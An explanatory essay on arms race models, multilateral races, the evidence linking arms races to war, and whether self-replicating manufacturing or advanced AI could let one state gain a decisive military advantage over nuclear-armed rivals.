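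The model becomes more alarming as countries are added. Suppose there are *n* identical states, each with reaction *k* to every rival and burden *a*. Each faces *n* − 1 rivals, so when all have the same arms *x*,

d*x*/d*t* = [(*n* − 1)*k* − *a*]*x* + *g*

and the race settles only if *a* exceeds (*n* − 1)*k*. This is a special case of a condition that Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, gave for any number of unequal states. With *a* = 1, *k* = 0.4 and *g* = 1, the results are as follows.

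| States | (*n* − 1)*k* − *a* | Where each state's arms settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 5 |
| 4 | +0.2 | They grow without limit |

The states in the fourth row of this example are no more hostile than those in the second, and any two of them alone would reach a stable level of arms. Adding a third state triples that level, and adding a fourth makes arms grow without limit.

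Following Richardson, Šiljak assumed that allies stop reacting to each other's weapons, and he showed that such an alliance can never destabilise a stable race. It can also stabilise an unstable one. If the four states in the example form two pairs, each reacts to only two rivals, and their arms settle at 5. However, outsiders may fear an alliance more than they feared its members separately. If each state's reaction to each enemy rises from 0.4 to above 0.5, their arms again grow without limit.

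Fear of an alliance may drive an arms race further than an actual alliance does. In *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, Hunter (1980) modelled three countries that each feared the other two would combine, and in the model their arms grew without limit. When two openly allied against the third, arms rose only until the weaker side approached parity, and then both sides cut back.

The largest omission from Richardson's model is choice. He said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Real governments can see where a race is heading, negotiate, run short of money, or buy a different kind of weapon. They may also react to the gap between a rival's arms and their own rather than to the rival's total. Richardson tried a two-country version of this and found that it always settled, however strongly each side reacted. He rejected it as inadequate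 because arms races do occur.

Later attempts to fit the equations to spending figures have had limited success. According to Smith, India and Pakistan seemed to follow a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but it appears to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. The model is best used to show why a level of suspicion that two countries can tolerate may be too much for four, but it cannot predict what any four countries will do.

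### Stronger than all the others combined

A state with several rivals must consider how many of them might attack together. Before the First World War, British policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Winston Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty, also worried about shipbuilding by small countries. "It is sport to them", he wrote. "It is death to us." He feared that their warships might end up on the enemy's side through purchase, diplomacy or duress.

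If a state trusts nobody and expects no allies, only a force that could defeat all the other states at once will look large enough. At most one state can have such a force. If A were stronger than B and C together, and B were stronger than A and C together, adding the two inequalities would make C's strength less than zero, which is impossible. A state that did build such a force would also come close to having a decisive advantage over the rest.

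If each state in Richardson's model reacts to the gap between its rivals' combined arms and its own, two identical states always reach stable levels of arms, as Richardson found. With three identical states, each faces rivals with twice its own strength, and arms grow without limit whenever the states react more strongly to the gap than to the burden of their own arms.

Geography can force a state towards the same goal. Jervis argued that before 1914 even a contented Germany, on bad terms with both France and Russia, would have needed something like the Schlieffen Plan, which was to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. But a Germany able to beat its neighbours one at a time could have dominated the continent whether or not it meant to. France and Russia therefore each had to come to the other's aid, which left Germany less secure than before.

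States can avoid such a race. If defenders can hold off three times their own number, each of four equal states is safe against the other three together, and none needs to outbuild the others. States that expect help from allies can also be secure with fewer arms. Jervis considered this expectation almost necessary for states' security requirements to be compatible.

Such help depends on trust, which is harder to maintain in larger groups. *Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare, 2021) models three states in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if all hold back and 0 if all arm. If A arms alone, B and C get 1/3 each by holding back, which is more than the 0 they would each get if both also armed. But either could raise its own payoff to 2/3 by arming too, leaving the other with −1/3. B and C therefore face a prisoner's dilemma between themselves even when they agree about A. Zagare cites laboratory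 experiments in which people cooperated markedly less in three-player versions than in two-player ones.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington doubted that three-sided races exist, and thought that apparent ones are really several two-sided races. Zagare points to the naval competition between Britain, the United States and Japan, which ended with a treaty at Washington in 1922. Britain and the United States united around an American proposal, then won Japan over by letting it keep a new battleship that it would otherwise have scrapped. In Zagare's game, too, if B and C hold together, they can offer A more to join them than A would gain by arming, and still come out ahead themselves.

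### Do arms races lead to war?

Grey wrote after the First World War that great armaments lead inevitably to war. The Roman maxim that anyone who wants peace should prepare for war implies that arming preserves peace. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) tested these opposing views on 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so that the index was high only if both were growing quickly. Disputes that followed an arms race nearly always ended in war, and the others hardly ever did.

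Wallace's result drew heavy criticism, and Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not replicate it. Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case, so most of his evidence came from two wars. His index could also be high when only one side was building up its arms. In Diehl's recount, disputes that followed an arms race were still more likely to end in war, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then combined different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes and found a significant link between arms races and escalation to war in every combination. The table gives one of her counts beside the earlier ones.

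| Study | Disputes after a race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's figures are the most credible of the three because they do not depend on a single way of measuring a race. A more recent, still provisional count of 2,324 confrontations between rival states gives a similar result, with war following 21 per cent of mutual build-ups and 8 per cent of the other confrontations. Disputes after an arms race were thus about three times as likely to become wars as other disputes, although about three-quarters did not. In some of these cases, war may only have been delayed. Sample found that many of the disputes Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that fought each other within five years.

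None of these counts supports the Roman maxim, but they do not prove Grey right either. More than half the wars in Sample's count began without an arms race. Richardson looked through historians' accounts of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929 and found mentions of an arms race in only ten.

In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries with a bitter territorial dispute may arm because they expect a war over it, and then fight one. The data would show an arms race followed by a war, even if the war would have happened without the arms race.

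## What changes when the weapons are unlike anything known before?

The arms races in Sample's count involved weapons that took years to build and that rivals could count with some effort, so a government that fell behind usually had time to notice and respond. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, considered what would happen if arsenals could grow within days and nobody could tell what they were capable of. He was writing about molecular manufacturing. Its best-known advocate, the engineer Eric Drexler, had proposed machines called assemblers that would put molecules together to make almost anything, including more assemblers. Nobody has built one, but Gubrud thought advanced AI could create much the same dangers without assemblers, because it could run mines, factories and armies with no human workers.

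### Arsenals that build themselves

In Gubrud's view, people limited the pace of weapons development in the Cold War more than materials did. Even engineers who believed the enemy was evil got tired, made mistakes and needed rest. A fully automated production system could run without stopping and produce more of itself. Assemblers would do this fastest. Gubrud supposed that a mature set of them might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes, multiply until it ran short of materials or energy, and then build the machines that would make the weapons. The whole build-up might take about a day.

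Weapons made this way would also be very cheap. Most countries have enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any in history, so a state without one would be deliberately holding back. Gubrud doubted this restraint would last. One state would begin to rearm, perhaps slowly and cautiously, and the others would notice and do the same.

Governments would also find it hard to tell who was ahead, because the weapons would be untested in war, many would be secret, and some would be "virtual", meaning designs that a state could quickly turn into hardware. A rival might place insect-sized sabotage devices near another country's missiles. States have usually tolerated spying in peacetime, but a country that found such devices might have no other warning before it lost its missiles.

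Cold War strategists distinguished two kinds of stability, and Gubrud thought that self-replicating production would undermine both. An arms race is stable if neither side can gain much by building up quickly, because the other will match it. But if forces double with each generation of machines, a state that starts one generation late has half as many weapons as its rival, and if it falls a few more generations behind, the rival could attack without fear of retaliation. A crisis is stable if neither side gains much by striking first. Gubrud expected rival fleets of small machines to mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit. As their numbers grew, the distance between opposing machines would shrink, and so would the time between an order to attack and its effect. The side that attacked everywhere at once could do great damage before the other could respond.

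A state that knew it was weaker might therefore start building early and in secret, and then feel compelled to use its lead before losing it. An established power that saw a challenger catching up might also attack. Either attack would be a preventive war, begun because the attacker expects to be weaker later.

### What a lead is worth

If two arsenals double at the same rate but one side starts earlier, that side's advantage depends on how many times its arsenal doubles before the other side starts. With a lead of *L* months and a doubling time of *T* months, the leader has 2^(*L*/*T*) times as many weapons.

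| Arsenals double every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| Five weeks | 6 times | About 1,350 times |
| Month | 8 times | 4,096 times |

The five-week figure is Carl Feynman's estimate for large self-replicating machines. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites it to argue that self-replicating machines don't have to be microscopic to be dangerous. Drexler himself envisaged much faster production systems, which could double a stock of capital in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), according to a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. At that rate, a power with a one-day lead would have about 400 times as much capital as its rival.

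A numerical advantage does not guarantee victory. If defenders can hold off three times their own number, as in the example of the four equal states, a state can start building nineteen months after a rival whose arsenal doubles every year and still be safe. If arsenals double every month, the delay can be no longer than about seven weeks.

Growth also has to stop somewhere. Suppose arsenals double monthly from one unit, and each country has materials for 1,024 units. The leader reaches its limit after ten months, when a rival that started three months later has 128 units. The leader's advantage is then eight to one, but it halves each month and is gone after three months. A leader that knows its large advantage will soon disappear is strongly tempted to use it.

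It is unclear how seriously to take the faster rates. Open Philanthropy's review, from about 2015, found no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was possible even in principle. The United States National Academy of Sciences had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would work. Hanson (2013), in *My Critique Of Drexler*, guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. In a July 2026 entry in the online notebook *Nanotechnology* (1995), the writer, who was once persuaded by Drexler's vision, observes that molecular technology keeps improving but has turned out much more like chemistry than like tiny rigid machines.

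Gubrud's figure of fifteen minutes is therefore a guess about machines that may never exist. But his argument requires only that a rival's arsenal can grow faster than a government can notice and react. Governments often take a year or more to agree on a new weapons programme, so even a doubling time of a few months would be a problem.

### Who would be ahead?

Gubrud thought a country could beat the rest of the world to molecular manufacturing only at great expense, and that its lead would be brief. The country would have "at most a few years" to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented a competitor from rising, or to face a rival with the same weapons.

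He also thought no country was likely to get that far ahead. The industry would probably develop in several countries at once, and nuclear weapons would remain a strong deterrent until the new machines were highly refined. Politicians might not dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and those in a democracy would recoil from an unprovoked attack on a major power. Meanwhile, the potential targets would be hurrying to catch up.

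Gubrud warned that military planners tend to assume the advantage will be all on their side. They imagine that the new weapon will work perfectly and that the enemy will behave as expected, take no simple precautions and never build one of its own. Americans had drawn similar conclusions from their easy victory over Iraq in 1991. But Iraq was outnumbered, had no allies and was using equipment a generation older, so the war was a poor guide to a fight against an equal.

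Gubrud's doubts about a decisive lead are hard to reconcile with his account of how fast arsenals could grow. If a build-up takes days, a country that is even a month ahead could have every weapon its resources allow before its rivals have any. The rivals' main protection would then be the leader's reluctance to attack, and the reasons Bostrom gives for such reluctance weaken as attacking becomes easier and less bloody. Gubrud considered it very plausible that a country with a sufficient lead could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties. He thought such a lead unlikely but expected rivals to fear it anyway, and he considered that fear the most compelling reason to expect a race.

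In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) used the term "leading force" for the organisation that first developed assemblers, presumably one controlled by a government or a group of governments. He expected it to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, which it would probably use to stop its opponents from catching up if the outcome of an arms race were in doubt.

He then went through the ways in which the democracies might avoid or manage such a race, and found something wrong with each.

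- **Banning the research at home** would hand the lead to a state where the public had no say.
- **A worldwide ban** would have no natural stopping point, because ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to the dangerous technologies in small and useful steps. Inspectors would also be looking for microscopic machines and software.
- **Suppressing the research by force** would mean conquering countries with nuclear weapons, and then trusting the conqueror to give up the research too and to police the world forever.
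- **An all-out effort to win** could not stay secret, and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could.
- **A balance of power** would be too fragile, because "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

Drexler took cooperation with the Soviet Union more seriously. Joint projects would give both sides the same technology, and the two countries had already flown a space mission together. But he compared the result to two frightened gunmen with weapons drawn, equal in power but each able to win by shooting first. He concluded that the democracies had to keep their lead and make it large enough that they would not panic and cut corners. He thought they also had to appear as unthreatening as possible while they developed automated defences, which he called active shields.

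Both men thus rejected a simple balance between armed rivals. Drexler wanted a trustworthy leader, while Gubrud wanted an international system of security and inspection set up before any confrontation began. Drexler's remedy requires the Soviet Union to believe that the leading force is trustworthy, but he had just explained why Soviet analysts would assume the worst.

Friendly countries can also drift into a race of this kind. In *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991) imagined how this might happen. Without a common enemy after the Cold War, the alliance between the United States, Europe and Japan loosens, and their trade disputes grow bitter. A Japanese laboratory builds the first molecular manipulator without inviting foreign researchers, and keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons. Despite this secrecy, a French laboratory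 soon succeeds by a different method, and the American defence department pays for a third version a year later.

Military strategists in each country then play out imaginary wars and are alarmed by the results. They keep finding more ways for a country with better technology to strike safely at all its opponents at once, and defences would come too late. Nobody is especially hostile, but the planners must prepare for what other countries could do, whatever those countries intend. The former allies end up in an accelerating arms race, each with "the quiet goal of preemptive use".

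The same chapter includes a happier scenario with the same technology. Trade and military cooperation survive, researchers publish their results, and secret military programmes fall behind because their staff cannot swap ideas with anyone. The people who take the technology most seriously see the least reason for conflict, since it promises to make everyone richer. The chapter presents these scenarios as possibilities, not predictions, so they are no evidence about which is more likely. They do suggest that habits formed before a breakthrough may matter more than who makes it. However, *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, warns that advanced nanotechnology threatens both nuclear deterrence and the trade that gives countries a stake in one another's prosperity.

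### The Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns and a top speed of more than 21 knots. It outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own, and made them obsolete. Britain's lead in the newest class was one ship, while The National Interest's *HMS Dreadnought Made All Other Battleships Obsolete* puts its previous lead at twenty-five first-class battleships.

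The table adds up the yearly figures that History Learning Site gives for dreadnoughts, leaving out the faster and more lightly armoured battlecruisers.

| By the end of | Britain | Germany | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1908 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1909 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 1911 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 1914 | 29 | 17 | 12 |

By the end of 1909, Germany had nearly caught up with Britain in dreadnoughts, the battleships that now counted most. It could hardly have caught up with the older British fleet. Critics at the time and historians since have blamed Admiral Sir John Fisher, who drove the Dreadnought project, for throwing away Britain's advantage. But Abbatiello (2016) points out in *Dreadnought, HMS* that other navies were already planning battleships armed entirely with big guns. If Britain had held back, its older ships would have lost their value anyway,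 and another navy would have had the first of the new ones.

*Dreadnought* (Ross, 2004) argues that the British chose to make existing battleships obsolete, including their own, because they expected to build new ones faster than the Germans, and they did. They had finished the first in about a year. A new weapon can therefore make the leader's old weapons obsolete while leaving its shipyards, money and trained workers intact. The country with the most of those is likely to lead again if it has time to use them.

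Britain had time to respond because battleships were slow to build and hard to hide, but it still misjudged the German programme. In March 1909 the government warned Parliament that Germany might be building faster than it had announced, and after a public outcry Britain ordered eight large warships instead of four. The secret speed-up never happened. If governments could be this wrong about ships that took years to build in well-known yards, they could make much larger mistakes about weapons they could not see.

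### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch the Sputnik satellite. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes could photograph only part of the country, and the flights over it ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. So American analysts had to estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, without knowing how many it had decided to build.

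| American intelligence estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| Later evidence for 1961 | About 4 ready for use |

The February 1960 forecast was at least thirty-five times too high. The first Soviet missile was huge, slow to fuel and easy to attack on the ground, so the Soviet leadership built very few and waited for a better one. The missile gap was in America's favour, since the United States had about a dozen ICBMs at the end of 1960 and several times as many a year later.

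Domestic interests also affected the estimates. The American air force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, usually gave the highest figures, and the army and navy gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. In 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites showed that the United States was ahead, and the Kennedy administration announced this in October. The United States kept building anyway. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union was building quickly to catch up.

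Gubrud saw the years from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to the Cuban crisis of 1962 as a mild warning of what molecular manufacturing might bring. He considered the arrival of ICBMs the most dangerous part, because an attack could destroy bombers and missiles on the ground with only minutes of warning. That made the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the American ones in Turkey, seem worth a direct confrontation. Neither side was sure it could survive a first strike, and both had plans to launch one if war looked certain.

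Still, both governments backed down, and the false estimates did not lead to war. The error was also correctable, because launch sites are visible in satellite photographs. Satellites would have been much less useful against the "virtual" arsenals that worried Gubrud, because they can't photograph a design stored on a computer.

### What carries over to AI

Military AI, like Gubrud's imaginary arsenals, is hard to count. Ferguson (2026) notes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that its main ingredients, including drone designs, computer chips and freely available AI models, are already widespread and fairly easy to conceal. A state can also hide or falsify software and the data used to train it. Large data centres are easier to find, but their size only roughly indicates what the software can do. Drexler (2025) observes in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that new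 methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result.

Governments will also struggle to measure how useful an AI system would be in a war. Drexler points out that systems which excel in controlled tests often fail badly against an opponent trying to defeat them. Governments also do not know what their rivals have already stolen or sabotaged. In 2023 investigators discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years.

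Both the weapons and the methods for making them are changing quickly. In Ukraine, according to Ferguson, drone makers in direct contact with front-line units release new versions within weeks. Drexler says AI is taking over more of AI research, which speeds up progress and makes it harder to forecast.

The great difference is in production. A state can copy a program in seconds, but it still needs factories, materials and workers to make drones. Ferguson reports that Ukraine makes and uses between 10,000 and 20,000 drones a day, an extraordinary number that still falls far short of an arsenal that rebuilds itself overnight. The fast-growth part of Gubrud's argument will apply to physical weapons only if AI learns to run most of the production chain. It may apply sooner to cyberattacks, where the weapon is itself software. (Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence is a question for the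 next section.)

Uncertainty about weapons drives the race in Gubrud's account, but Drexler now sees it as a reason to cooperate. He argues that no government can be confident of winning an AI race, because it doesn't know which methods will work, what its rivals have or how quickly either will change. More intelligence-gathering will not remove these doubts. The long-term prospects are clearer, since advanced AI should eventually let governments produce far more of almost everything, including defensive equipment, and check agreements without exposing every secret. A government that understood this would weigh an unpredictable contest against a large gain that its rivals could share.

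He also argues that certainty about who will win could be more dangerous than doubt, because the losing side might take desperate measures. It might, for example, explode a nuclear weapon high above the coast to burn out the electronics in its rival's data centres, gambling that the rival would not respond by attacking cities. Under this argument, a state that is pulling ahead has some reason to welcome its rivals' doubts about the outcome.

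The missile gap is a problem for this view, because Americans in 1960 were deeply uncertain about Soviet strength and responded by building more missiles. Drexler's argument should persuade a government that is racing to win, since it shows that trying to win is a poor bet. But a government that is racing because it fears losing may conclude the opposite and build more weapons as insurance against what it doesn't know. Uncertainty has the same effect in the stag hunt, where hunters who are unsure of each other go after rabbits instead of cooperating to catch a stag.

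Drexler partly allows for this. He does not ask governments to give up their present positions, and he accepts that they may compete for some time before turning to defence. The first steps he proposes are small, such as joint work on safety standards and methods of verification, and a government could take them while continuing to arm. Ferguson argues that reliable verification of AI weapons is nearly impossible. If he is right, the cooperation Drexler proposes would have trouble getting beyond those first steps.

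### The case that new weapons spread slowly

Many scholars of military technology would question whether any of this would happen quickly. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. The dreadnought was expensive but still a battleship, so rich navies could copy it fairly quickly. Aircraft carriers required new kinds of officers, training and tactics as well as money. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan developed the idea much further, and most navies never tried to adopt it.

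Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take decades to have their full effect, and the country that benefits most is the one that spreads them through its economy, which may not be the one that made the first breakthroughs. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the science of chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of ordinary engineers and using machine tools widely. If AI follows this pattern, having the best model a few months before other countries will matter much less than having many people who know how to use AI.

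Even a weapon that has spread may not decide wars. Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the results of battles over the past century have depended heavily on how armies use their forces. Troops can survive very powerful weapons if they disperse, take cover and coordinate their movements with supporting fire, but are slaughtered if they don't. Biddle attributed the one-sided result of the 1991 war to the combination of advanced American technology and Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, which fits Gubrud's warning against treating that war as typical. Abbatiello records that the *Dreadnought* itself missed the Battle of Jutland because of a refit, and that its one notable success was ramming a submarine.

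Ferguson's account of recent wars gives some support to both sides. He reports that drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, only a few years after artillery and bombs caused most of them, a fast change by any historical standard. But he also blames American failures against Iran on a military that had not reorganised around drones and AI, even though the United States had the world's most advanced AI industry. His judgement about such a recent war is contestable, but Horowitz would expect this kind of failure.

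These arguments give reason to think a sudden, decisive lead is less likely for any weapon that people must learn to build and use. They apply less strongly to the case Gubrud cared about most, in which machines do the learning as well as the building. An AI that could design a weapon, run the factory and plan the campaign would remove much of the human delay that Horowitz and Ding describe, though generals and politicians would still have to agree to rely on it.

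Slow diffusion can also prolong a lead. A state that reorganises while its rivals cannot may stay ahead for decades, as the United States has with its large aircraft carriers.

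## Could one state gain a decisive advantage through AI, and keep it?

To gain control over its rivals, a state with the best AI would have to turn it into power that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist, and do so before the rival caught up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that this could well happen. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". One of his examples was the 1991 war against Iraq, which the American-led side won easily with technology two or three decades ahead. Gubrud considered that war a poor guide to a fight between equals, but Aschenbrenner argued that a few years of AI-driven research would leave the two sides unequal.

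### How a small lead could widen

The argument starts with AI that does AI research. Sytsma used an estimate that automating this research would make software progress three to six times as fast. At the recent pace, better software doubles what developers can get from the same computing power about every six months. Suppose one country is six months ahead, so its software is twice as good. It then automates its research and progresses four times as fast. Over the next six months its software improves sixteenfold while its rival's only doubles. The rival then automates too. It is still six months behind, but the leader's software is now sixteen times as good as the rival's instead of twice as good.

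The speed-up could be smaller, because experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is. Rivals also copy advances, and Sytsma assumed that only a quarter of the speed-up would last as a gap between the two countries.

A similar argument applies to whole economies. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, points out that economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. Two economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size, so if America's economy is eight times Britain's now, it will still be eight times as large in fifty years. But if AI and robots could do all the work, including building more AI and robots, growth might speed up, and a leader could then increase its relative lead. The table shows a simple case in which each economy's growth rate is proportional to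 its size, with the larger starting at 4 per cent a year and the smaller at 2 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 24 | 50 | 1.92 | 26 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 25, so it must break down before then. It also assumes that each country grows only from its own ideas and machines. If the smaller country can copy or buy the larger one's technology, the smaller one will grow faster too.

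Sytsma's simulations allow for such copying, and only about a fifth of them returned to parity. When capital moved quickly to wherever it was most productive, a three-month head start led to a hundredfold income gap within twenty years in 46 per cent of runs, and a two-year head start did so in 62 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, and Sytsma drew the number that controls this from a range in which more than three-fifths of the values make progress self-reinforcing. The simulations therefore show what could follow from an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but not how likely one is.

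### Why wealth may not be enough

James Fearon, who wrote about the gunslingers, doubts that even an enormous lead would let one nuclear power dominate another. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more can outbid a strong one.

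North Korea is the obvious example. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state conquer a country with no nuclear weapons, or take territory that a nuclear rival cares little about. But the state would have to overcome a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate before it could threaten that rival's survival.

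### What a disarming strike must do

The most detailed case that AI could make this possible comes from Govind Pimpale, the blogger who would count an advantage as decisive only if its owner were willing to use it. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* and a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that the attacker could use known technologies, such as satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, rather than superintelligence or weapons that nobody has thought of. These known technologies now cost too much to build in the necessary numbers, but AI could lower the cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence is bound to lose. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence could win.

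Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mostly by doing the work of engineers and administrators. The accounts of the two rocket companies he cites do not quite support this. Research and overheads make up between half and 70 per cent of their spending, so removing both entirely would cut costs two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production, which is possible, but a guess. Among the reasons Pimpale gives for thinking it could is that a device satellites use to determine their orientation can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker sells so few and has to test each design so thoroughly.

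Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, considered the same problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive, though they are less certain than Fearon is.

Submarines are the hardest target. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint clues from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite pictures of the wake on the surface. Pimpale suggests adding satellites with lasers, which can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and drones that would then follow it. The defender could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, keep its real ones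 in guarded waters near home, or even put some in a large lake. Still, submarines have been vulnerable before. In the mid-1980s the commander of the American Pacific Fleet believed that his forces knew where all the Soviet missile submarines in his area were.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In peacetime most of these trucks sit in known garrisons, where a surprise attack could destroy them. In a crisis they scatter, and the attacker must find all of them at about the same time. AI suits this task because states already collect more satellite pictures than their analysts can look at. But the defender can respond with netting, tunnels, dummy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires advanced technology.

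Silos do not move, so the attacker has to hit them before their missiles launch. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which may be long enough for the defender to launch on warning, before the first warhead lands. Missiles fired on a low path from submarines near the coast could arrive in ten minutes or less. The attack would also be huge. Pimpale cites a 2006 calculation by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that the United States would need about 2,890 warheads to destroy 799 fixed targets in Russia. He thinks better accuracy would let the attacker use fewer and smaller warheads, reducing deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

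The attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, and other countries bury some command bunkers 700 metres deep, where they might survive even a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to make a difference here, and the hardest to assess. A cyberattack could delay a response while missiles were on their way, but some forces can act without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass the decision to officers in a bunker if nobody could reach the leadership.

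### What a 95 per cent success would leave

Winter-Levy observes that even if AI helped the United States destroy 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 10 per cent would be devastating. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and might have 1,000 by 2030. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. The last column of the table assumes that China fires all its surviving warheads at the United States, each on a separate missile and without decoys, and that the United States spreads its interceptors evenly among them.

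| China's warheads | Share destroyed | Warheads left | Expected to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 90% | 60 | 36 |
| 600 | 95% | 30 | 10 |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | Fewer than 1 |

Not all of China's warheads can reach the United States, so these numbers are somewhat high. But even with a strike that worked 95 per cent of the time, the attacker could still lose ten cities, and few leaders would accept that to remove a rival that was not attacking them.

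The rows for 99 per cent show why Pimpale emphasises missile defence so heavily, since a strike and a defence that are each inadequate alone might be enough together. But decoys would largely undo this result. If each of the six surviving warheads came with nine decoys that the defence could not tell apart from it, the same 44 interceptors would be shooting at sixty targets, and between three and four warheads would get through. Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to solve this problem. The state facing the strike could then turn to weapons that do not fly through space. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that states could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, as smugglers already do with drugs.

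Surviving warheads would also be spread unevenly. A large missile submarine can carry up to about 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one submarine may face far more than 5 per cent of the arsenal.

Some strategists think even partial success would be worthwhile. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government already at war might agree if it was convinced that its enemy was about to launch. Fearon considers this mutual fear in a crisis more dangerous than a planned attack in peacetime.

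### Why nobody can rehearse it

An attacker can test many parts of its plan separately, by firing missiles at dummy silos, practising following submarines and running its software on old satellite pictures. But it cannot test the whole plan against a real enemy that is trying to survive. It also cannot safely try out malicious software on the enemy's command networks, because an attempt that the enemy noticed might look like the start of a war. It would have to build a copy of those networks, which could only be as accurate as its knowledge of closely guarded secrets.

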